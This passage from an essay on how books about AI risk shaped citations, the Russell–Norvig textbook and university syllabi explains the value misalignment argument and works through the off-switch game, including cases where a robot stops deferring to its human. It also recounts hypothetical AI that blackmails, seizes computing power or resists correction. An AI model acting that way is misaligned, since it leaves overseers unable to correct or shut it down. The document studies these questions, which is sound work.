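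The earlier paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a simple model of agents that acquire resources in pursuit of different goals. It too examines ideas of Bostrom's, but the thesis it sets out to formalise comes from Omohundro (2008). Even a substantive reference to *Superintelligence* may therefore give the book too much credit. Bostrom developed and popularised the thesis, but mathematicians could already have found it in Omohundro's much shorter text, published six years before the book.

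These are well-known papers rather than a random sample, so they don't show how common each kind of citation is. Passing citations are probably more common in machine learning, because a book with little mathematics is easier to cite in an introduction than in a proof.

### Later alignment papers

Alignment researchers still cite the books. In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues cited *Superintelligence* and a 2012 work by Bostrom. They also cited a technical paper on using debate to supervise AI, a review of mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), and a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Bostrom had to cover all of these subjects himself in 2014, as far as anyone could, but researchers can now choose a more specialised source for nearly every one.

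A researcher who wants to improve the assistance game needs the equations, which Russell's group published in a 2016 paper, three years before *Human Compatible*, so she has little technical reason to cite the book as well. A researcher who works on learning from human preferences will cite Christiano and colleagues, whose paper cites Bostrom. If she doesn't also cite Bostrom herself, a count of citations to *Superintelligence* won't include her work, even if his concern about AI reached her through their paper.

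Because the field has grown, raw citation totals would tend to hide a fall in the share of safety papers that cite a book. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) reports a significant increase in research activity from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* shows increasing growth from 2016, which it attributes partly to the spread of deep learning. If, for example, 20 of 100 safety papers cited *Superintelligence* in one year and 80 of 1,000 did some years later, its annual citations would have quadrupled while the share of papers citing it fell from 20% to 8%.

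A falling share would not necessarily mean that the book's influence had faded either. The sociologist Robert Merton called it "obliteration by incorporation" when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source. This may be happening to instrumental convergence among alignment researchers, who can expect one another to know the term. Most of the machine learning researchers in Field's survey barely knew it, so outside alignment research a missing citation more likely means that the author had never come across the idea.

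## What the leading AI textbook took over

A student who never reads an alignment paper may still meet the value misalignment argument in an introductory AI course. Russell is more likely to put it there than Bostrom or the others, because he and Peter Norvig write the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (AIMA). The third edition came out in 2009, five years before *Superintelligence*, and the fourth in April 2020, less than seven months after *Human Compatible*. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig moved the argument from the second-to-last chapter to the first and changed their definition of an AI system to fit it.

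### How widely universities use it

AIMA first appeared in 1995, with a second edition in 2003. A 2011 LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, put the number of universities using it at 1,200. By December 2023, the authors' own list of adopting schools had 1,549 entries. AIMA is also among the top-ranked AI textbooks in Open Syllabus, a database of university reading lists, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the book recommendation site Five Books.

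These figures show only how many students could encounter the argument, since a course may never reach the relevant chapters. They also count each school once, whether it has 30 AI students or 900. Most of these schools already used AIMA before the fourth edition came out, so its popularity owes little to what Russell and Norvig now write about risk.

In June 2026 Pearson still listed the fourth edition on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, and there is no reliable report of a fifth. Students who buy the book today therefore get an account of AI risk that predates ChatGPT by more than two years.

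### What the third edition already contained

The 2009 edition mentions the Singularity on page 12. On page 27 Russell and Norvig describe guaranteeing that "what we create is really Friendly AI" as a concern, and they return to the subject in chapter 26 of 27. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), that chapter's section on ethics and risks has a paragraph or two each on lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, people's lost sense of being unique, harmful uses of AI and a loss of accountability, followed by three and a half pages on the possibility that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

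They asked whether AI is riskier than ordinary software and considered three ways it could go wrong:

- The system's estimate of the state of the world may be wrong. A missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
- Its utility function, the formula for how good each outcome is, may be wrong. A system with the objective of minimising human suffering might end the human race, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise.
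- Its learning may lead to behaviour that nobody intended.

In 2009 Russell and Norvig considered the problem with learning the most serious, and they quoted Irving John Good's 1965 prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would design even better machines. They took their remedy from Yudkowsky, who wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start while allowing for flaws in their own designs. They added that a static utility function would not work, because a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that revises its own values might notice that people kill insects for having primitive brains, and conclude that it may kill people for the same reason.

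The textbook also covered instrumental goals. It cited Omohundro's hypothesis that even a chess program could be a danger to society, and Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might take over the Earth's resources to build more supercomputers.

So the second and fourth premises of the value misalignment argument were in the standard textbook five years before the first of the five books. They came mostly from two 2008 papers, one by Yudkowsky and one by Omohundro. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was pleased that its work was "getting such mainstream academic exposure". A teacher who first discussed the danger with students in 2012 may have got the idea from AIMA, but she could not have got it from anything Bostrom published in 2014.

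The textbook's discussion was limited. It came near the end of a very long book, and much of it surveyed other people's views, perhaps inaccurately. A commenter on the 2011 post pointed out that Russell and Norvig described the challenge as "mechanism design" with "checks and balances", terms that suggest many agents restraining one another. He didn't recognise this as Yudkowsky's proposal, and thought Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him.

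### The case against the standard model

Early in the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig describe AI as the study and construction of agents that do the right thing, as defined by the objective people give them. Russell and Norvig call this the standard model. Alex's reading notes, *Russell Norvig Chapter 01*, reproduce their list of other fields that work the same way. Control theorists minimise a cost function, operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards, statisticians minimise a loss function and economists assume that people maximise utility.

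*Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2020) then rejects this model as a long-term basis for AI. In the preface, Russell and Norvig no longer assume that the objective is "fixed and known by the AI system". They define AI systems more generally, so that an agent may be uncertain what the people it works for really want. The old definition becomes the special case in which the agent has no such uncertainty.

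Section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines", gives the reasons. Unlike chess, driving does not come with a built-in objective. A self-driving car whose only objective was safety would stay in the garage, because every road has some risk. If designers let it leave, they must decide how much risk to accept for a faster journey, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for the passenger's comfort. These questions are hard to answer in advance.

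Even a chess program is safe only while it can do nothing but make moves on the board. If it could act beyond the board, it might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make distracting noises or take over extra computing power. Russell and Norvig argue that such behaviour would follow logically from making victory the only objective and would not be insane.

In a laboratory, researchers can correct a bad objective by resetting the system and trying again. The authors think this stops working once capable systems operate in the real world, and that the harm grows with the system's intelligence. They state this as plainly as they describe search algorithms, although LeCun had disputed a similar point with Russell on Facebook seven months earlier, arguing that designers notice bad objectives and change them. A student who reads only the introduction could easily mistake Russell's side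 of an ongoing dispute for the settled view of the field.

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*, a LessWrong post from September 2020, transcribes these passages and welcomes the change of tone. The 2009 edition had reported the views of Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, whereas Russell and Norvig made the case themselves in the first chapter of the 2020 edition.

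They develop this further in section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI", where they quote Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control and explain the gorilla problem. If AI were a black box from outer space, they write, it would be wise to open it cautiously. But people design AI systems, so they argue that a loss of control would be a design failure. They blame the fixed objective, and illustrate the problem with King Midas and a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

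*Superintelligence* is the only one of the five books they name in these passages on control. They list it among the things that made the concern more widespread, along with recent advances in deep learning and public statements by Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and the astronomer Martin Rees. The citation is a passing one, since the chapter would make the same argument without it, but it shows that they thought the book had affected opinion. *The Alignment Problem* came out after the textbook and *The Precipice* only weeks before it, so neither could have influenced the text.

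### Where the new approach appears

The new approach comes up in four chapters besides the introduction. Pearson also sells a Global Edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, which orders the chapters differently and adds one, so a reference to "section 22.6" may send a reader to the wrong subject. The Global Edition numbers here come from its contents list.

| US edition | Global Edition | Subject |
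|---|---|---|
| 1.1.5 | 1.1.5 | Why the standard model is inadequate |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Risks and benefits, including loss of control |
| 16.7 | 15.7 | Unknown preferences and the off switch |
| Chapter 18 | Chapter 17 | Assistance games |
| 22.6 | 23.6 | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| 27.3 | 28.3 | Ethics of AI, including safety |

The technical sections closely match Russell's three principles in *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Section 16.7 shows what this uncertainty achieves. Section 22.6 covers inverse reinforcement learning, a way to learn about preferences from behaviour. Assistance games combine all three principles.

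### The off-switch result

In both books, Russell tells a story about Robbie, a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet, who is busy. Robbie can book the room, switch itself off, or defer to Harriet, who can then let it go ahead or switch it off. As far as Robbie knows, the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to Harriet, with every value equally likely. These numbers come from *Human Compatible*, and Neth (2025) repeats them.

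- Booking at once is worth the average of that range, which is +10.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth +18. There is a 60% chance that the room has a positive value, in which case it is worth 30 on average and Harriet agrees to it. In the other 40% of cases she switches Robbie off, which is worth 0. The total is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Robbie should therefore defer to Harriet and leave its off switch working. Letting her decide is worth 8 to it, because in 40% of cases she prevents a booking that would have left her 20 worse off on average. Robbie doesn't need an instinct for obedience or a rule against disabling the switch.

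The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Write *P*(*u*) for the probability density that Robbie gives to each possible value *u* of the room. The expected utility of booking has a negative part and a positive part:

EU(book) = ∫₋∞⁰ *u* *P*(*u*) d*u* + ∫₀^∞ *u* *P*(*u*) d*u*

If Robbie defers, Harriet stops every booking with a negative value, so the first part becomes zero:

EU(defer) = 0 + ∫₀^∞ *u* *P*(*u*) d*u*

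The first integral in EU(book) is never positive, so deferring is never worse than booking, and it is better whenever Robbie gives any probability to a negative value. Deferring is also never worse than switching off, because the remaining integral is never negative. This is an instance of a general theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility.

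Uncertainty about the objective helps only if the machine can learn more about it. If Robbie had no way to consult Harriet, it would treat the room as worth 10 and book it, just as it would if it knew the value was 10. A machine with many possible objectives and no new evidence can average them, and it then behaves like a machine with one fixed objective.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues had published the underlying model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They stated its two main assumptions: the robot is uncertain what the human wants, and the human is somewhat rational. The result can fail if either assumption is false.

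### When the result fails

If Robbie is sure the room is worth between 10 and 60, booking it is worth 35 on average, and so is deferring, because Harriet would always agree. Robbie gains nothing by asking, so it will book without asking if interrupting her reduces the value at all. Even with the original range, it should ask only if the interruption reduces the value by less than 8.

That is harmless if Robbie is right, but if the room is actually worth −20, Robbie has ruled out the true value and will book without asking. Robbie can also stop deferring over time, because its range narrows as it watches more of Harriet's decisions and it gains less from consulting her. Harriet then depends on Robbie having learned correctly by the time it stops.

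Now suppose Harriet makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, whatever the room is worth, she lets through that fraction of the bad bookings and blocks the same fraction of the good ones. Deferring is then worth

(1 − *e*) × 18 − *e* × 8 = 18 − 26*e*

which is more than 10 as long as *e* is below 8/26, or about 31%. Harriet can be wrong quite often and still be worth asking.

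This tolerance depends on how uncertain Robbie is. If it thinks the room is worth between −5 and +60, booking is worth 27.5 and asking a Harriet who never makes mistakes is worth about 27.7. Booking becomes the better choice if she makes mistakes just 0.7% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance. A robot that is too certain and knows that the human is irrational has less incentive to let her switch it off, but one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful.

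Harriet can also be wrong through no fault of her own. She may refuse the room because she thinks cheaper ones are available, when Robbie has seen that this is the last room in town. If Robbie can't tell her in time, it will expect her refusal to be a mistake and may estimate that acting before she can refuse would serve her interests better. Machines that know more than their supervisors, which are the subject of *Human Compatible*, would often be in this position.

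Neth raises two further problems. A machine might not value learning, because the theorem about free information holds for agents that make choices and revise their beliefs in the standard ways, and a machine might work differently. Even a machine that values learning might not learn people's actual preferences. If Harriet's answer is only an unreliable sign of what she wants, the negative part of the calculation does not shrink to zero.

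In chapter 1, Russell and Norvig summarise the result by writing that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". This is too strong as a claim about machines in general, because a designer could give a machine that incentive without any uncertainty by rewarding it directly for accepting shutdown. The claim is slightly too strong even when Robbie's only aim is Harriet's benefit and Harriet never errs. If Robbie is unsure of the room's exact value but certain that it is at least 10, Robbie gains nothing by asking. Robbie has a positive incentive to defer only if it thinks the booking might leave Harriet worse off.

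The proof also assumes that Robbie's only aim is to satisfy Harriet's preferences. Developers train today's chatbots on examples and feedback, and can't simply write such an aim into them. The result is best understood as an answer to the fourth premise, that a capable machine with a wrong objective will resist correction. It describes one kind of machine that would not resist, but doesn't show how to build it.

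### Assistance games and learning from behaviour

In the off-switch game, Harriet only approves or refuses. An assistance game lets both players act over a longer period. The human knows her own preferences and the robot does not, but both receive the same payoff, which depends on her preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does.

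Russell illustrates this with paperclips and staples. Harriet values a paperclip at some amount between 0 and 100 cents, and a staple at 100 cents minus that amount. Robbie considers every amount equally likely. Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose she values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55. Alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10, rather than one of each, worth $1. But Robbie would take two staples to mean she strongly prefers them and would make 90 more, worth $49.50, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, worth $50, for a total of $51. She does better by giving up ten cents now to show Robbie that her preference is weak. With these numbers, she should make one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between about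 44.6 and 55.4 cents.

Robbie can read "one of each" as "I don't mind much" without being given a code, because each player works out what the other will do. An observer who assumed that Harriet was acting as if alone would wrongly conclude that she valued the two items exactly equally.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the rewards and the machine finds behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the rewards. If a commuter regularly takes a longer road with no tolls, a machine can infer something about how much she values her time compared to her money. It tries out possible reward functions and favours those under which her choices make sense.

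However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that assigns zero reward to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all choices equally good. The machine therefore needs further assumptions to choose between reward functions. It must also avoid adopting the rewards as its own. A robot that watches Harriet make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee. The assistance game avoids this problem by making her preferences the robot's objective from the start.

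Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and published algorithms for it in 2000 with Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known sceptics about AI risk. Researchers can work on inferring preferences without accepting Russell's reasons for considering the work urgent.

Chapter 27 returns to the difficulties. It is hard to infer people's preferences from their choices, because those choices are the product of a very complicated mind. A chess player who blunders away her queen, for example, did not want to lose it. People may also lack consistent preferences, alone or as a group, in which case it isn't clear what a machine should try to do for them. Russell and Norvig place safety in the same section as other ethical questions such as fairness, privacy and the future of work.

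### How much still assumes a fixed objective

Most of the textbook still teaches the standard model. Russell and Norvig acknowledge in *Artificial Intelligence* that almost all AI research has worked within it, and that "almost all of the technical material in this edition reflects that intellectual framework". They say this is perhaps unfortunate, and describe work on the alternative as "some early results".

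In the Global Edition, the sections on risks and benefits, unknown preferences and inverse reinforcement learning take up about 10 pages. Including the whole 19-page section on the ethics of AI brings the total to about 29, and the introduction's case against the standard model and the passage on assistance games would add a few more. That is roughly 3% of the book's 1,050 or so pages before the appendices, which overstates the share because much of the ethics section covers other topics.

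Students therefore read in chapter 1 that fixed objectives are the wrong foundation, and in chapter 3 start learning to search for the best route to a fixed goal. This order is defensible because the off-switch result requires probability and utility theory, and assistance games also require game theory. Much of the older material also carries over. A robot in an assistance game can treat Harriet's preferences as a hidden fact about the world, like the position of an object it can't see, and AIMA already covers planning with hidden facts. So 3% understates how much of the book is relevant to the new model. But a student who skips the sections on the new model could finish the course able to build only the kind of machine that Russell and Norvig warn about.

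Readers may remember even less. Alex's notes include the value alignment problem and the example of the chess program that resorts to blackmail, but on the section about risks and benefits Alex writes only that it looks at "how it could all go horribly wrong". These notes are only one example, but many students probably remember about as much of the chapter.

### Russell on both sides of the transfer

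Russell is an author of both *Human Compatible* and AIMA, so the textbook's adoption of the popular book's argument is much weaker evidence than it would normally be that the field has taken it up. He also co-wrote the off-switch paper with the roboticist Anca Dragan, one of the textbook's contributing writers, and others. AIMA's fourth edition shows that Russell had changed his mind since 2009 about how to define AI, which readers of *Human Compatible* already knew, but not that he had persuaded his colleagues.

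Norvig is a partial exception, because he put his name to the new definition without having written *Human Compatible*. The Foresight Institute's *AI*, a page about his talk on the new edition, summarises his view that the difficult part of AI is "deciding what you want to optimize" rather than the algorithms. This is close to Russell's point about objectives, but the topics listed next are ethics, fairness, privacy, diversity and autonomous weapons, not losing control of superhuman machines. Norvig may accept the second premise mainly because of problems that existing systems cause.

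AIMA would probably contain much the same new sections even if Russell had never written *Human Compatible*. The papers on assistance games and the off switch had already come out in 2016, and the work on inverse reinforcement learning is much older. In 2014 Russell was already saying that value alignment should be an "intrinsic part" of the field's mainstream agenda. A textbook of this size takes years to revise, so he and Norvig must have been working on the fourth edition while he was writing *Human Compatible*. The case that *Superintelligence* influenced the textbook is slightly better, since it may have added to the public attention that made the subject respectable enough for chapter 1, but Russell was convinced of the problem's importance before it came out.

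The transfer matters for teaching because a lecturer who wants to cover the argument no longer needs to assign a philosopher or a popular book. The course text contains the argument, along with a short proof that students can check. But its inclusion does not show that lecturers use those sections. Any effect on researchers' familiarity with the argument will take time to appear. A researcher of the median age in Gates's 2022 interviews who learned AI from AIMA as an undergraduate would have used the third edition or an earlier one.

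### Other textbooks

Textbooks by other people are a better test of whether the field accepted the argument, since their authors weren't promoting a book by Russell. The computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* in 2023. They added chapters on deep learning, causality and the social impact of AI, and gave every chapter a section on social impact. In the preface, they argue that everyone who studies or builds AI needs to know how it might affect society.

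Poole and Mackworth therefore shared the view that students should learn about harm throughout the course instead of in one lecture at the end, and in this their change went further than AIMA's. But in the preface they present social impact as an addition that covers beneficial and harmful applications, and they do not redefine the agent or propose that machines should be uncertain about their objectives. They had three years to follow Russell and Norvig's new definition, but they still describe an agent with "complex preferences" of its own, much as AIMA did before 2020. Public debate about biased algorithms and automation would be enough to explain the new chapter, without any influence from the five books.

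Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the usual textbook on the subject, reached its second edition in 2018. Reinforcement learning is a very pure form of the standard model, because the agent's whole purpose is to maximise a reward signal that comes from outside it. Sutton and Barto warn that an agent may find unexpected and undesirable ways to earn its reward, but they treat this as a difficulty in designing rewards and keep the reward signal as the foundation of the field. Their position seems closer to that of LeCun, who expects engineers to correct bad objectives, than to that of Russell, who wants to stop giving machines fixed ones.

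Teachers who want more than a few sections can now use a specialised textbook, *Introduction to AI safety, ethics, and society* (Hendrycks, 2025). It has room for far more than AIMA's 30 or so pages on the subject, but it will mostly reach students who have already chosen a course on safety, whereas AIMA reaches those who signed up to learn about search and neural networks.

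## University courses that assign the books

Russell and Norvig made the value misalignment argument easy to teach by adding it to AIMA, but each lecturer still decides which chapters to set and whether to assign one of the five books as well. The choice depends heavily on the kind of course, because teachers of introductory AI, AI ethics, philosophy of AI and technical AI safety want quite different things from a reading.

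### Why there is no good count

No Open Syllabus counts are available for any of the five books. The Open Syllabus database, which ranks AIMA highly, has 21 million English-language syllabi from 140 countries and could in principle show how many courses assign *Superintelligence* and whether *Human Compatible* has overtaken it. Such counts would need careful interpretation.

The project's founders collected their first million syllabi from university websites, according to The Living Library's *What a Million Syllabuses Can Teach Us*. That method misses syllabi that teachers keep behind a login. For *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) looked for American syllabi on fairness and ethics in computing and asked other academics to contribute, but ended up with only 24. They blamed the small number on paywalls and restricted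 access.

A public syllabus may also leave out the readings. The official syllabus page for *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, a University of Utah course, covers grading and late penalties, but the readings are on a separate website (Brown, 2023). A database that collected only the official page would list no books or papers for the course.

Searching reading lists for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can also turn up texts he didn't write. *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which a study group adapted from a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, includes two. It requires a text on "Superintelligence" from the essay series *AGI safety from first principles* in its first week, and its optional readings include a summary of a report called *Reframing Superintelligence*.

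### Introductory AI

A student can learn the argument from chapter 1 alone of AIMA's fourth edition, and lecturers assign that chapter. *Tentative Course Schedule* (2025), for the introductory course ECS 170, lists it as the reading for two lectures. UC Santa Barbara's *CS165A* assigned it for the first lecture of autumn 2025. But the first lecture also has to cover how the course works, and students probably read an introductory chapter less carefully than one they need for the homework.

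The introductory course at UT Austin spent more time on the subject in autumn 2024, when its first week covered "Introduction, AI Ethics and Society". Students had to read chapter 1 to the end of section 1.1. The rest was optional, though the instructors recommended at least skimming it. The chapter numbers match AIMA, and if the class used the fourth edition, the required reading included the case against the standard model and the optional reading included the section on losing control of AI.

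Some students may still be reading the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, from 2009. Rutgers' *CS 440* (2025) assigns chapters 1 and 2 at the start of term, then sections 14.1 to 14.3 for probability and conditional independence. Those section numbers fit the third edition, since chapter 14 of the fourth is about reasoning over time. In the third edition's first chapter, Russell and Norvig mention the danger from AI only in passing.

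Courses assign the technical sections on the new model less often. In the first eight weeks of the Santa Barbara course, students read chapters on search, games, logic, probability and learning, but none of the chapters that cover the off-switch result, assistance games or inverse reinforcement learning. The schedule includes sessions on "Agentic AI" and on systems that look up documents before answering, so the lecturer was willing to add new material. A lecturer could still leave safety until the last week of term.

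Russell gave the closing lecture of Berkeley's introductory AI course, CS 188, in spring 2021. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, he reviews the methods students had learned that term and identifies the part of each that assumes a known objective: the goal and costs in search, the loss function in supervised learning, and the reward in reinforcement learning. He wants to rebuild all of them without that assumption. He then presents assistance games and the off-switch result, and concludes, "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI".

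Russell also mocks some common objections, such as the claim that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Students in that lecture heard most of *Human Compatible* in about an hour without having to buy it. Because Russell wrote the book, the lecture is no better evidence than AIMA that other academics had accepted its argument.

### AI ethics and society

Few AI ethics courses existed in 2017. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) gives two examples, one at Stanford and one at the University of Kentucky, where students approached computer ethics through science fiction. For the risks of AI, it refers teachers to section 26.3 of the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its list of six works on machine and robot ethics does not include *Superintelligence*.

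Harvard put ethics into its ordinary computer science courses instead. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes an AI course that taught Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions to earn reward, together with the ethics of self-driving cars. Students discussed what a car should do when it cannot avoid a collision. Russell's argument would have fit naturally here, because somebody has to write down the reward in a Markov decision process and may get it wrong, but the course focused on which moral theory the car should follow.

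At least one computer science department did assign a whole book. DeChant (2018), in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, taught a spring course at Columbia that began with *Superintelligence*. The reading schedule at Columbia University covers all 15 chapters in four of the course's 27 or so meetings:

| Date | Chapters | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | 1–5 | Paul Allen, "The singularity isn't near"; Ed Felten, "Why the singularity is not a singularity" |
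| 29 January | 6–10 | None |
| 31 January | 6–10, continued | Joanna Bryson on how policymakers should approach AI; the 2016 AI100 report |
| 5 February | 11–15 | None |

DeChant also assigned critical readings. Allen and Felten both argue against the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, and Russell complains in *Human Compatible* that the AI100 report dismisses superhuman robots. Three of the four sessions were titled "Superintelligence?"

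Bostrom does not appear on the schedule after 5 February. The class moved on to regulation, unemployment, predictive policing and autonomous weapons, and read most of Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* and all of *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. When DeChant returned to safety in March, he assigned two papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the original paper on assistance games. So even in 2018, a teacher who thought *Superintelligence* worth reading in full used papers to cover research on the problem.

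It is hard to tell how unusual DeChant's choice was. Andrews and colleagues had a language model score 24 syllabi on 20 criteria, but the criteria concern justice, for example whether a course's learning outcomes are connected to algorithmic fairness. A course on machines escaping human control could score badly on that criterion even if it assigned a lot of Bostrom's writing.

The sample probably missed most courses that assign these books. It came from searches for phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus" and from requests for contributions at a conference about access and equity, where few people are likely to teach Bostrom.

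Casey Fiesler and her colleagues published a larger survey in 2020. According to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), it covered 202 courses on technology ethics and sorted what they taught into 15 topics. The University of Amsterdam course that *Explaining Predictions* describes, on subjects such as fairness and transparency, belongs under "AI & Algorithms", but so would DeChant's four meetings on Bostrom. Because a count by topic cannot separate the two, the survey is less useful for this question than its size suggests.

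### Philosophy of AI

Philosophy courses make the most use of Bostrom's book. Dorst (2021) made *Superintelligence* the only required book in *Philosophy 3930*, a spring course at the University of Florida. His students read all of its 15 chapters except chapter 11, on worlds with many competing superintelligences. This took eight of the 15 weeks, usually at two chapters a week.

Dorst's students spent the first three weeks on the history of intelligence testing and whether IQ measures anything objective, then read Alan Turing, John Searle and Daniel Dennett on whether machines can think before turning to Bostrom's book. These topics gave them reasons to ask what it would mean for a machine to greatly exceed people in intelligence, as Bostrom claims is possible. According to the course description, they were to "critically evaluate" the book on the basis of these earlier topics.

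The features that make *Superintelligence* awkward for an engineer are advantages for a philosopher. It has long chains of argument and few equations, and students can attack its premises without writing code. It has also aged less for philosophy teaching, because a claim about what nearly any goal would give a machine reason to do doesn't depend on how engineers build the machine. Ord's *The Precipice* fits courses on existential risk and longtermism, at least one of which assigns its opening chapters as core reading in the first week. Neither Dorst nor DeChant assigns *Life 3.0*.

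These courses are for philosophers and for computer scientists who choose an ethics elective. Dorst's syllabus is good evidence that academic philosophers took up *Superintelligence*, but almost no evidence that AI researchers did.

### Technical AI safety

Teachers of technical safety have moved away from the books. The best early list comes from CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. Its *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* seems to date from 2016 or soon after and gives each entry a priority, with 1 the highest. Only three of the works that offer a broad view of the problem get a 1: Turing's 1951 radio talk, a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, and *Superintelligence*, chapters 1 to 10 and 12. AIMA gets a 2, and only for chapters 1 to 17, which don't include the third edition's discussion of risk.

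The bibliography was influential for a while. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its *AI safety syllabus*, tells students to use the bibliography rather than the syllabus's own reading list. But there were always other introductions to the subject besides *Superintelligence*. Krakovna (2016), in *Introductory resources on AI safety research*, chose readings "for relevance and/or brevity", and her suggestions for a general audience are articles, blog posts and web pages.

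University courses since 2023 rely on papers. At Utah, Brown assigns papers for nearly every session and uses AIMA only for its chapter on Markov decision processes. Hazan lists *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* among dozens of papers and posts for *AI Safety & Alignment*, a Princeton seminar whose newest readings are from 2023, but he doesn't mark either book as required. In a later version of the course, *COS 598A*, students choose readings for a session on misuse from suggestions that include papers and a company report from 2023 and 2024.

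Harvard's first course on AI safety began only in autumn 2025, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, written by its head teaching assistant. Barak's reading lists in *CS 2881R* (2025) for the sessions on training, recursive self-improvement and deception include none of the five books. All five texts students had to read before the session on training date from 2022 or later. CS120 at Stanford (2025) "builds mainly on technical AI research papers", and students must cite further papers in their final projects.

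The change is clearest in the readings teachers assign on one subject, machines that pursue an incomplete or wrong objective. The table gives a selection from each reading list.

| Course or list | Date | Readings on wrong objectives |
|---|---|---|
| *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* | About 2016 | *Superintelligence*; *The Basic AI Drives*; *The Value Learning Problem* |
| DeChant, Columbia | 2018 | *Superintelligence*; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
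| Brown, Utah | 2023 | *Goal Misgeneralization*; *Inverse Reward Design* |
| Hazan, Princeton | About 2023 | A blog post on specification gaming; *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* |
| Barak, Harvard | 2025 | *Reward Hacking*; *Scheming AIs*; *Inverse Reward Design* |

Some courses teach Russell's ideas through research papers, which a count of book assignments would not include. Both Brown and Barak use *Inverse Reward Design*, which came from Russell's group at Berkeley. It has the machine treat the reward its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as definitive. Students who study the paper learn a version of Russell's central idea in a form they can implement. Brown's students also read the original assistance game paper and heard a guest lecture from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote it.

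Courses also still teach Bostrom's subjects, but from newer texts. In 2021 Dorst taught the intelligence explosion from chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*. In 2025 Barak taught it from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* and forecasts by the research group Epoch AI, both from that year. Open Casebook's *Threat 1*, teaching material for law students, still uses Bostrom's phrase "the control problem", but its required reading is a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika. An AI impact course at Rose-Hulman has a session called "Provably beneficial AI", which is Russell's phrase.

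This comparison makes the decline look a little more clear-cut than it was. The CHAI bibliography was a long list for people planning to do research, and a course with 13 lectures has to leave out most of a list that long. DeChant taught policy as well as safety. Harvard had no earlier course on the subject, so nobody took a book off its syllabus. New teachers had much better alternatives than they would have had in 2016.

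Age is part of the reason. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* warns that *Superintelligence* "has little focus on modern deep learning systems". That is a serious drawback in a course like Barak's, where each lecture has a student experiment, such as trying to make a model lie by giving it an impossible task. Bostrom can explain why one might worry about such a model, but his book has no experiments for students to run.

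Stanford's course page suggests another possible reason. According to the page, white men in rich countries have written much of the work on existential risk, and the course intentionally draws on a broader range of scholars. All five books are by men from rich countries. It is hard to tell whether this affected the choice of readings, since a course built on research papers had little use for the books anyway.

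Purpose-written textbooks have not clearly replaced the books. The most obvious candidate is Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which covers safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics and governance. The Center for AI Safety recommends it among key books on the risks of AI in *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, but the Center also developed it. None of the courses in the table uses it, though only Barak's was certainly taught late enough to do so. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S*, on AI alignment, states that "There will be no textbook." Hendrycks reaches students mostly through his papers, such as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Brown's session on existential risk uses.

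### What assignment shows about students

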